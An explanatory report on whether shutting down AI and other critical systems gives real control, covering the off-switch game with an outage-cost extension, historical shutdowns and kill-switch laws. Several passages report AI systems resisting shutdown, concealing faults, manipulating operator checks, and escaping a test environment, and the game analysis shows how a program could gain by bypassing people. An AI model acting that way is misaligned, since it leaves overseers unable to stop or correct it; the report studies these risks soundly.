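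A machine that could suffer would be a different case, even if it couldn't plan or argue. British miners once depended on ponies to haul coal underground, and an act of 1887 gave the ponies some legal protection. Similarly, if an air plant felt something like pain when overloaded, the people who breathed its air would have a reason besides safety to build a second plant. They could presumably keep using the first one in the meantime, since their lives would be at stake, but they would owe it whatever relief they could manage.

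A machine that could also plan, understand reasons and object to its treatment would have a stronger claim. Gunkel (2015) describes two ways to regard robots that look after people. They can be seen as tools, which nobody needs to care about, or as companions that take the place of a person, which people would increasingly need to care about. He finds neither view satisfactory. If a machine had a mind, the tool view would be plainly wrong. Under Pettit's theory, owners who could rewrite its goals or switch it off whenever they liked would dominate it, however well they treated it.

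Sparrow sees this as a conflict between the AI's freedom and people's. The fixed motives that would make people safe from the machine would also take away its freedom to form its own motives. People could avoid the conflict by not building such a machine, and he thinks the danger to human freedom is already a strong reason to stop research that might lead to one.

If a city has already built a machine with a mind to run its air supply, the position of a human engineer is a useful guide to how to treat it. The council may not beat the engineer, silence her or make her work without rest, and it should listen when she says the job has become unbearable. But these protections don't entitle her to decide who breathes. The machine could have similar protections, including somebody to hear its complaints and rules about when people may switch it off, while the residents keep control of the air.

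## Does shutdown mean anything if it harms those who order it?

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected people to feel greatly humbled. In another talk that year, he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote his remark about turning off the power and ask how hard that would be.

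Turing didn't mention the harm that turning off the power could do. In 1951 it would have done very little, because computers did calculations and nobody's heat or air depended on them. The *outage cost* is the harm people suffer because a machine they depend on has stopped. If the people of Zion turned off all their machines, the outage cost would be their lives.

### Four things the claim may mean

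Suppose a program runs the boilers that heat a town. One January night it lets the pressure rise to a dangerous level, and a councillor says, "We can shut it down." She could mean any of four things:

1. *The technical means exist.* There is a switch, somebody can reach it, and it works.
2. *Somebody has the authority.* The rules let the engineer beside the switch use it, or she can quickly reach a person who may give the order.
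3. *Somebody is willing.* The people with authority would give the order even though the town would go cold.
4. *It would have the expected result.* With the program off, the pressure would fall.

Shutting down a boiler is usually technically simple, but shutting down an AI model may not be, because people can copy the software. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to others that every copy is gone.

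Barnett cites a RAND report on how governments might stop a dangerous AI system that was copying itself from server to server. Its options include shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disrupt electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded. They would also stop many machines that nobody wanted to stop, so the outage would do enormous harm.

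Even when the off switch works, the chain of authority for using it can fail. For example, an engineer may have to wake a manager, who has to wake the council. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. In one of its scenarios, a system checks who is giving it orders. If the system could manipulate that check, it could treat its real operator as an impostor and ignore the command.

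Shutdown may also fail to produce the expected result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If the heating program has already sent bad settings to 500 controllers in people's homes, turning it off may prevent further damage, but it leaves those settings in place.

Shutdown ends the danger only if all four conditions hold. Suppose the chance that the switch works is 0.99. If it works, the chance that somebody has authority is 0.95, the chance that this person is willing is 0.2, and the chance that stopping the program has the expected result is 0.9. The chance that shutdown ends the danger is then

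0.99 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.17

These figures are invented, but they show where effort would help. A perfect switch would still leave the chance at 0.17, while doubling the willingness to 0.4 would raise it to 0.34.

### Why people may be unwilling

Several recent papers on AI name dependence as a reason people might not intervene. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they need to take a system offline but won't. They may rely on it for revenue or to run an essential service, or powerful people may have invested in it. The controllers may also have staked so much money and reputation on the system that they can't admit there is a problem.

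*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without doing immense damage, and says that halting AI could one day cut off people's livelihoods. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly says that shutting down AI inside power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilisation. Both papers describe what could happen but don't count how often people have refused to stop a dangerous system, so they can't show how likely a refusal is.

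They also leave open whether refusing to shut a system down would be a mistake. A council that keeps the boilers running has made a sensible choice if the outage would do more harm than the fault, but a council or a company can also refuse for bad reasons.

One bad reason to refuse a shutdown is that somebody else will suffer the harm of continuing. Suppose the fault in the heating program is likely to cost residents £3 million, while shutting it down would cost them £0.5 million and the heating company £1 million. Shutdown is worthwhile, since it costs £1.5 million in all and saves £3 million. But if the company makes the decision, it has a reason to refuse, because it would lose £1 million and save nothing.

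A shutdown would cause a certain and immediate outage, while the danger it is meant to prevent is only probable. Barnett says that growing dependence would make the losses from restraining AI development more noticeable, but that the risks of continuing would probably outweigh those immediate losses. If he is right, governments could refuse to act even when acting was worth it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines loss of control partly as people losing the ability to reliably shut down a model. It is unclear whether this definition covers a town that has a working switch but will never use it. Such a town still meets the first two of the four conditions but no longer meets the third.

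### Shutdown as a threat

Shutdown can be used as a remedy, to stop a harm that has begun or is about to begin. It can also be used as a threat, to change behaviour beforehand, and nobody has to carry out the threat if it succeeds.

A threat works only on something that responds to it. Threatening to switch off an overheating boiler won't cool it down, but the company that owns the boiler may well respond. If the council says it will close the heating plant unless the company replaces a worn safety valve, it is threatening the company with the loss of the plant.

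In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling studied threats that would also hurt the person who carried them out. Someone who makes such a threat often hopes not to carry it out. The other side knows this and may not believe him. A threat of shutdown is therefore weaker when the outage would do more harm to the people who order it.

Suppose the company would save £1 million by keeping the old valve and lose £5 million if the council closed the plant. The company's expected loss exceeds the saving only if the chance of closure is more than 20%. In January, when closure would leave the whole town without heat, the company may reasonably think that chance is close to zero. A summer deadline would be one of Turing's "strategic moments", because residents need little heat in July and the threat is easier to believe. A summer closure would still worry the company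 because it might run into the autumn.

Schelling also examined how people make costly threats believable. One way is to give up the choice beforehand. The council could pass a rule that closes the plant automatically if it fails an inspection. The company would then have good reason to replace the valve, but if it didn't and the plant failed, the town would lose its heat even if the council wanted to keep the plant open. Another way is to divide a large threat into small ones. The council could threaten to close one boiler this week and another the next. Each step would hurt the residents less, so the company would be more likely to believe the threat.

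*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a threat of this kind between countries. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threatening state doesn't rely on the machine it would disable, so it would lose no service by acting, though it might face retaliation. Barnett admits that leaders may be unwilling to commit to enforcing limits on AI, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to act against someone else's.

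A machine that could plan might itself respond to the threat of shutdown, either by behaving well or by hiding its faults. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* suggests that a superintelligent AI might prioritize concealing its presence so that nobody would try to deactivate it. Barrett and colleagues likewise consider a system that manipulates the information it sends back to its operators. In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid shutdown. Threatening such a machine could therefore make shutdown less useful as a remedy, because people can't stop a harm they haven't noticed.

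### Shutdown as a remedy

A remedy doesn't depend on anybody believing in it beforehand. Shutdown is worth using as a remedy when the expected harm of continuing is greater than the outage cost:

*p* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *c* is the harm the outage would cause. Suppose the town's engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance that a boiler will explode tonight and kill 100 people. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 deaths. If turning off the heat during a hard frost would probably kill five people, the engineers should keep the boilers running and move people away from the plant. On a mild night, when the outage would endanger hardly anyone, they should turn the boilers off.

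This comparison should include only the harm that shutdown would prevent. If the boiler had a 1 per cent chance of exploding even after somebody turned it off, shutting it down would save one expected life instead of two.

The calculation assumes that the machine will let people stop it. A program with a fixed goal, such as the grid program that had to keep the lights on for as many hours as possible, may have an incentive not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have an incentive not to disable its off switch.

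### The off-switch game

They describe a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. In the town, the robot could be the heating program, which has thought of a new plan for running the boilers. The game goes as follows:

1. The plan is worth *U* to the residents, where *U* is positive if the plan is good for them and negative if it is bad. The residents know *U*. The program knows only how likely each value is.
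2. The program moves first. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the residents, switch itself off, or tell the residents about the plan and wait.
3. If the program waits, the residents either let it go ahead or switch it off.
4. Carrying out the plan gives the residents *U*. Switching off gives them 0.

Suppose the program thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20. Its three options have these average values:

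- Going ahead at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is worth 7 because the residents approve the plan when it is good and use the switch when it is bad. The switch therefore adds 6 to what the program could achieve on its own. Since the program's goal is to do what is best for the residents, it has a reason to keep the switch working. It treats their use of the switch as evidence that the plan was bad.

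In general, waiting adds

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the program thinks possible, and max means the larger of two values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative if the human chooses rationally. It is positive whenever the program thinks that the plan could turn out either good or bad.

The result depends on the program's uncertainty. If the program were certain that the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking, and it would lose something if the person might refuse by mistake. Sometimes a machine should ignore the person it serves. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

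The human's choice must also depend on how good the plan is. If lightning had a 50 per cent chance of switching the program off regardless of the plan's value, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the program would do better by going ahead.

Designers can't solve the problem simply by making machines as unsure as possible about what people want. More uncertainty makes a program more willing to wait, but a program that has no idea what people want is not much use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the program has more actions to choose from.

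### Adding the outage cost

In the original game, switching off is worth 0 by definition, because the paper measures every other outcome against it. That is harmless mathematically, but it leaves the outage cost out of sight. The following extension is this report's own. Let 0 now stand for an ordinary winter day with the heating on. If the residents switch the program off, the heating stops and they lose *c*, so the outcome is worth −*c*. They will use the switch only if the plan would be even worse than that. The value of letting them decide becomes

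E[max(*U*, −*c*)]

If the harm from an outage is 15, the expected value with the switch is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5. Going ahead without asking is still worth 1, so the switch adds 1.5.

| Outage cost *c* | What residents do about a bad plan | Value of letting them decide | What the switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switch off | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | Switch off | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | Switch off | 4 | 3 |
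| 15 | Switch off | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | Either, since both cost 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | Put up with it | 1 | 0 |

Each extra unit of harm from an outage lowers the switch's value by 0.3, because there is a 0.3 chance that the residents will need it. Once the harm reaches 20 units, the switch adds nothing, even though it works perfectly and the residents have every right to use it.

The theorem still holds, so waiting is never worse than going ahead as long as the residents choose rationally. But at an outage cost of 20 the program no longer gains by waiting, and a few mistakes are enough to change its choice. Suppose the residents make the wrong decision one time in ten. With no outage cost, waiting is still worth 5.7. With an outage cost of 15, it is worth

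0.7 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15) + 0.3 × (−0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 20) = 0.6

Going ahead at once is worth 1, so even a program whose only goal was to do what was best for the residents would now have a reason to bypass them. Dependence can therefore make such a program less likely to offer the switch, in addition to making people less willing to use it.

### What the game assumes

The most doubtful assumption for a city is that people know *U*. Few residents could judge a plan for running boilers. If they couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one, they would know only that plans are worth 1 on average. They would then approve every plan, and the switch would add nothing even if using it did no harm. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players have only partial information. The value of a city's off switch may depend on having an engineer who understands the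 plans and whom the council trusts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human mistakes, but assume that people make more of them when less is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and finds that it depends on only five statistics.

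The game also has just one decision, and the robot can learn only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. The whole argument depends on the machine having the objective of doing what is best for people, and neither a boiler nor the grid program has that objective.

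The extension adds the assumption that the same people bear both the outage cost and the harm from a bad plan. In a real town, the plan might overheat the flats near the plant, while an outage would most endanger elderly residents on the edge of town. No single value of *U* or *c* would then be right for everybody, and the residents would have to settle the matter politically.

### Stopping less, or for less time

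So far the residents have had to choose between stopping everything and stopping nothing. Other options can reduce the harm an outage causes, sometimes to almost zero.

A veto harms the residents least. If they can reject the new plan and have the boilers run as they did yesterday, a bad plan does them no harm and their say is worth the full 6. A fallback is nearly as good. If engineers can run the boilers by hand at a loss of 4, being able to stop the program adds 0.3 × (20 − 4) = 4.8. Barrett and colleagues list several interventions short of shutting an AI system down, such as changing its instructions, adding safeguards to its connections with other software, or putting a different AI in charge of it. They reserve emergency shutdown for extreme cases.

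Shutting down half of a service does not always reduce the total harm. Suppose a bad plan does 20 units of harm across a whole town, and a complete outage also does 20. If both harms are spread evenly, turning off half the town does 10 units of harm there and leaves 10 in the other half, so the total is still 20. A partial shutdown helps when cutting off the first half of the town does less harm than cutting off the second. If people who lose their heat can stay with friends who still have it, the outage might do only 4 units of harm, and the total would fall to 14. A partial shutdown helps even more when one part of the machine is causing all the harm and the rest can keep running.

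When nobody knows which part is at fault, people can stop the parts one at a time. Suppose a town has ten boilers, each with its own controller, and one controller is faulty. Engineers could switch off each boiler in turn for an hour until they found the one causing the trouble. The town would never lose more than a tenth of its heat, but the search could take ten hours, and the fault would go on doing harm in the meantime. A machine that could plan might also use those hours to prepare, so this method is better suited to finding a faulty machine than to stopping one that is working against its operators.

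A short shutdown can do almost no harm even when a long one would be deadly. In the coal mine described earlier, methane would take five hours to become explosive once the fan stopped, so an engineer could stop the fan for a half-hour repair and restart it well before then. A person who can't breathe without a ventilator has no such margin unless somebody stands by with a hand pump.

Good information about a machine also reduces the harm done by shutting it down. Barnett describes an international agreement under which countries would stop training AI models above a certain size but could keep using the models they already had. This would spare people who depend on them, but it would work only if monitors could tell training from ordinary use. If countries didn't trust the monitors, they might have to power off their chips altogether and let inspectors from rival states check, and people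 would lose the existing models too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that redundancy may keep an essential service running during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a harmful system make it harder to stop. The town therefore benefits most from a second set of boilers if a different program runs them.

### Is costly shutdown still control?

Some services have no veto, fallback or safe partial stop, and an outage would still do serious harm. People can draw two conclusions about the off switch for these services.

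One answer is that shutdown keeps its value for grave harms. The earlier rule, rearranged, justifies shutdown when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *H*. Suppose an outage would kill ten people.

| Deaths if the feared disaster happens | Probability above which shutdown is justified |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |

The worse the disaster a shutdown would prevent, the less likely that disaster has to be to justify the shutdown. A patient may agree to lose a leg to live, and few people would say that losing the leg meant he had no real choice. In the same way, a town that would turn off its heat to prevent an explosion has real power over its boilers, even if it never uses that power for anything less.

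The other conclusion is that the town has control in name only. If an outage does 15 units of harm, residents will put up with a plan that does 14, and with the next one too. A company that knew this could keep doing harm just below that level without fear that the town would use the switch.

The definition of control that Chin and colleagues use partly supports this view, because it covers only goals that people can plausibly attain. They say that in social and economic life, which goals are attainable depends on people's resources and on the options that earlier choices have left them. A town that never installed any other heating can't plausibly aim to turn off its boilers in January and stay warm. Chin and colleagues also say that people can lose some control by setting self-defeating goals, and lose all of it by ceasing to exist. The people of Zion would lose control in both ways if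 they turned off all their machines.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different harms. People will accept harm up to the level an outage would cause before they use the switch. If the switch works and they are willing to use it, it protects them against anything worse than that, but not against anything milder.

How much control people gain from being able to shut down a machine depends partly on how much the shutdown would harm them. A family that turns off its electric heater faces one chilly evening, so the switch gives them a good deal of control over it. In Zion, a total shutdown would kill everyone, so the ability to order one gives people almost no control. Hamann's unstated premise, that an ability is not control if using it would do too much harm, is roughly right for Zion. It is too broad for most real towns, where the harm people would accept from a shutdown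 depends on what will happen if they do nothing.

The value of a shutdown switch also depends on whether people can adjust the system while it runs. Residents who can change the heating program's plans can deal with minor harms that way and save the switch for disasters. If they can only switch the program off, they must put up with every harm less severe than an outage.

The table of probabilities also makes the decision look easier than it would be. Suppose a council shuts down the heat whenever the chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people is just above 1 per cent. In about 99 cases out of 100, ten people will die in the cold when no disaster would have happened. On average the policy saves slightly more lives than it takes, but the council will find it very hard to explain this to the families, and after the first such case it may never give the order again. It could set the threshold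 beforehand and let an automatic device act on it, but somebody would still have to choose the number and defend it afterwards.

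## What happened when people shut down systems they relied on?

Governments and companies have stopped real systems that many people were using, although the council that turns off its town's heat and then has to face the families is invented. Japan went without its nuclear reactors after the accident of March 2011. Ukrainian electricity companies lost remote control of their networks in December 2015 and ran them by hand. In June 2026 an American AI company withdrew its two newest models because of a government order.

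### Japan's reactors

Before the Fukushima accident, reactors supplied 25 to 30 per cent of Japan's electricity, depending on the measure. By May 2012 they supplied none. No single person ordered the shutdown. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered automatic shutdowns at 11 reactors, and the tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to close it because seismologists expected a large earthquake there. The company agreed, although he had no legal power to compel it.

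Most of Japan's other reactors stopped one at a time. Japanese reactors have to shut down for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, the government wanted new safety tests before any restart, and utilities also waited, by custom, for the local governor's consent. The last of the 54 reactors stopped on 5 May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none ran until August 2015. Japan lost a quarter of its power gradually, as people kept declining to restart reactors, so the utilities had almost 14 months to find replacements.

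Japan's power companies ran their gas, oil and coal stations harder and brought old ones back into use. Imports of liquefied natural gas rose from about 70 million tonnes in 2010 to about 87 million in 2012. People also used less electricity. In summer 2011 the government ordered large users in and north of Tokyo to cut their peak demand by 15 per cent, and car makers moved shifts to the weekend. Peak demand on the Tokyo utility's grid fell about 18 per cent, from 60 gigawatts in 2010 to 49 in 2011, though milder weather and damaged factories account for some of the drop. Japan had no widespread power cuts apart from the rotating ones of March 2011, which resulted from the tsunami damage.

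The government estimated that replacement fuel cost Japan about ¥3.6 trillion extra in the financial year 2013, or some ¥28,000 per person. This probably overstates the cost of the shutdown alone. The government assumed that fuel replaced all the reactors' former output, although energy savings had replaced part of it, and used fuel prices that a weak yen had pushed up.

The shutdown may also have caused deaths by raising electricity prices. Prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and much less in others, partly because some utilities had relied more heavily on reactors. Households used less electricity where it had become more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compared deaths at different temperatures and prices and found that higher prices went with more deaths in very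 cold weather. It estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that hold 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600 (1,280 ÷ 0.28). By comparison, one projection put the eventual cancer deaths from the accident's radiation at about 130, although the evacuation killed many more people than that.

About five million people died in Japan in those four years, so 4,600 would be a rise of roughly 0.1 per cent. An effect that small is hard to separate from other changes, such as the government urging people to save electricity just as prices rose. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied those campaigns in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) by comparing regions with different saving targets. They found extra deaths especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people were using less air conditioning, and concluded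 that most of the saving came from motives other than money. The two papers disagree about the season and the cause, but both attribute deaths to people using less electricity in homes that still had it.

Neither paper settles whether closing the reactors was right. Answering that would also require counting the deaths from burning more coal and oil, and weighing them against the harm a second accident might have done, which nobody knows.

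Reversing the shutdown has been slow and only partly possible. By the end of 2024, utilities had restarted 14 of the 54 reactors and decided to scrap 21. The restarts came after new safety rules, expensive building work and lawsuits.

### Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The people who depended on the grid had no say in the shutdown. The companies couldn't trust their control systems, so they sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within one to six hours.

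The control system took much longer to repair. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later, and that crews still had to operate breakers by hand. The companies supplied homes through most of a winter without part of the automation they had come to rely on. This must have taken more staff, and workers might have had to drive out to deal with faults that an operator could once have handled from a desk.

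The three companies could work by hand, even though people are too slow to run a large grid that way, because they didn't have to balance supply and demand from second to second. Power stations elsewhere in the country did that automatically. A distribution company mostly decides which lines are connected, and a person at a substation can do that well enough. It also helped that the Ukrainian companies had older equipment that could still be operated manually. Zetter pointed out that working by hand might be harder in the United States, where many networks have no manual controls.

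### Two AI models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a few partners who use it to defend software against attack. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary.

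The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It didn't order a shutdown, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Its other models stayed available.

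Legally, this was an export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department notify one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use against an AI model unprecedented. The law firm also notes that, under the department's published opinions, remote use of software had not counted as an export. People use Fable 5 remotely, receiving its answers but not the model itself.

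The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, as saying that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor weaknesses, which other companies' models could find too. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to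 S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no rule required them to.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for the same sort of reason that the Texas operators tried to spare hospitals. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, ending a shutdown that had lasted 19 days for most users.

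The shutdown ended when a much narrower block replaced it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and, in more than 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work, but this disrupts users far less than losing the whole model did.

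A lawsuit provides some evidence of the harm done during the 19 days. Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion told the court it had lost the tool at the centre of its development work overnight and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". A company asking a judge for help has a strong incentive to emphasise its losses. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so Legion presumably had another way of writing software the week before. Its better argument was that competitors move so fast that it could never make up the lost time.

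Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, which hosts websites, warned customers on 13 June that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing. Netlify closed the notice two days later, while the model was still unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. That could have been serious if an attack had come during those weeks. None of these accounts describes anyone losing power, heat or water.

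### Why people could bear it

| Case | Time to prepare | What took over | Who paid | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors | Almost 14 months until the last one stopped | Gas, oil and coal stations, and saving | Everyone who bought electricity, and perhaps old or poor people most | Years, and never for 21 reactors |
| Ukraine's grid | None | Crews working by hand | Customers for some hours, then the companies | Hours for the power, months for the control system |
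| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours | Older models and other companies' models | Customers and Anthropic | 19 days, or 14 for some users of Mythos 5 |

In all three cases, people stopped using or lost one way of providing a service, then got the service another way. Japan, for example, stopped using its reactors but still had electricity. Hamann's question in Zion was about stopping the light, heat and air themselves, and we can't learn from these cases how a city would cope with that.

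It also mattered that people already knew how to use the replacement. Japanese utilities had run gas-fired power stations for decades, the Ukrainian crews knew their substations, and Anthropic's customers had been using the older models earlier that week. Having time to prepare seems to have mattered less. The Ukrainian companies had none and restored the power within hours, because they already had everything they needed. Japan used its 14 months to arrange fuel that it would otherwise have had to find at once.

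The people who decide on a shutdown are often not the ones who suffer from it. A governor who withheld consent for a restart did not live in a cold flat two hundred miles away, and the Commerce Department did not lose its programming tools. Japan might have avoided some of the deaths by cutting old people's bills in winter and telling them plainly to leave the air conditioning on in summer.

These cases can also make shutdown look easier than it is. Governments and companies tend to stop the things they can manage without, so few real shutdowns are unbearable. Ukraine is a partial exception, because attackers chose what to stop. Even there, they interrupted the supply to only three regions, and the rest of the country could still send power to those regions.

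### What a fallback needs

A plan to shut down a machine has to cover anything the machine will still need afterwards, as well as what people will need. The Fukushima reactors that were running on 11 March 2011 shut down within seconds of the earthquake, as designed. But the fuel in a stopped reactor keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of what it produced at full power. For the second reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, that was roughly 150 megawatts, and it was still more than 10 megawatts a day later. Pumps had to carry this heat away. The tsunami knocked out most of the electricity supply that the pumps and their controls needed, and three reactor cores melted.

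Manual operation requires handles that a person can turn, and people who know which ones to turn. The handles may be cheap if the builders put them in at the start, but the people cost more. Staffing one post day and night takes about five workers, since a week has 168 hours and each of them works about 40, less holidays and illness. A company with ten substations would therefore need 50 people, which at £40,000 each comes to £2 million a year. It is much cheaper to train the existing repair crews and call them out when something happens, as the Ukrainian companies did, but then the company can't cut those crews as its automation improves.

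*Restart* requires power stations that can start without power from the grid, and these have to be tested. North American rules require a test at least once every three years. Portugal's two stations both failed at first in the April 2025 blackout. In the Texas freeze of 2021, the cold that threatened the grid also caused most of the units meant to restart it after a collapse to break down or lose output at some point. Keeping such stations available is still cheap. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, paid its restart stations roughly $65 million a year at the start of the 2020s, or about a dollar a person.

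*Separate sections* let engineers stop one part of a system and keep the rest running. The eight islands of working grid in Spain after the blackout are an example. Sections cost money because each needs its own equipment and controls. They can also be too separate, like the grids of eastern and western Japan, so engineers want connections they can open and close.

*Reserves* are spare machines and stocks. International Energy Agency members that import oil must hold stocks equal to 90 days of their net imports. The price of spare power stations depends heavily on when one buys. In PJM's auctions, keeping one megawatt of generation available for a day cost about $29 in the year that began in June 2024 and about $270 in the next, when demand from new data centres was growing. At those prices, an extra gigawatt on standby costs about $11 million in the first year and $99 million in the second,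 so a grid operator that waits until it obviously needs reserves may pay nine times as much.

A backup is less useful if it depends on the same things as the original. Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 because the government's letter named only two models. If it had named the company, the older models would have become unavailable too, and only customers with a second supplier would have had a fallback. Some customers may have given up their fallback without noticing. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns in particular about business software that moves to the newest model automatically. If a programmer hasn't kept the old settings, the old model may no longer do the job even if it is still available.

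Drills show whether any of this works. American hospitals have to run their emergency generators under load for half an hour every month. Netflix went further and wrote a program that switches off its own servers at random during office hours, so that engineers are at work when weak points appear. A power company can't cut off customers at random, but it can practise on one substation on a mild day, when a mistake would leave a few streets without power for ten minutes.

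How much a town should spend on a fallback depends on how often it expects to need one. The town with a single heating company stood to lose £16 million in a winter without heat, or £5 million if it had electric heaters ready, so the heaters would save it £11 million in such a winter. If that happens one winter in 20, the heaters are worth up to 11 ÷ 20 = £0.55 million a year. If it happens one winter in 100, they are worth up to £0.11 million. The heaters are also worth something in winters when nobody uses them, because they limit what the company can charge, so a council that counts only the savings from winters without heat will buy too little.

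### Laws that require an off switch

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Once the article's requirements take effect, the people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar, and to ignore or reverse its output. Under Article 15, makers can use backups and fail-safe plans to make these systems robust.

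The meaning of "a safe state" depends on the system. For an AI system that advises on maintenance, it probably means a blank screen and a manual. For one that controls the voltage of a grid, a halt is safe only if another controller takes over within seconds, so the maker can't meet the requirement with a button alone. The Act is less clear about people outside the plant. A heating system could stop with its valves closed and its pressure low, which engineers would consider safe, while the flats it serves went cold.

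In 2024, California nearly enacted a law, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. When shutting a model down, developers would also have had to consider that doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill gave no method for weighing that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it singled out models by their size and expense, whether or not anyone was using them for something risky.

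The US Congress took up the idea after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). The bill has not yet become law.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if they earn at least $500 million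 a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid what it was doing from its monitors, or did something unintended that caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

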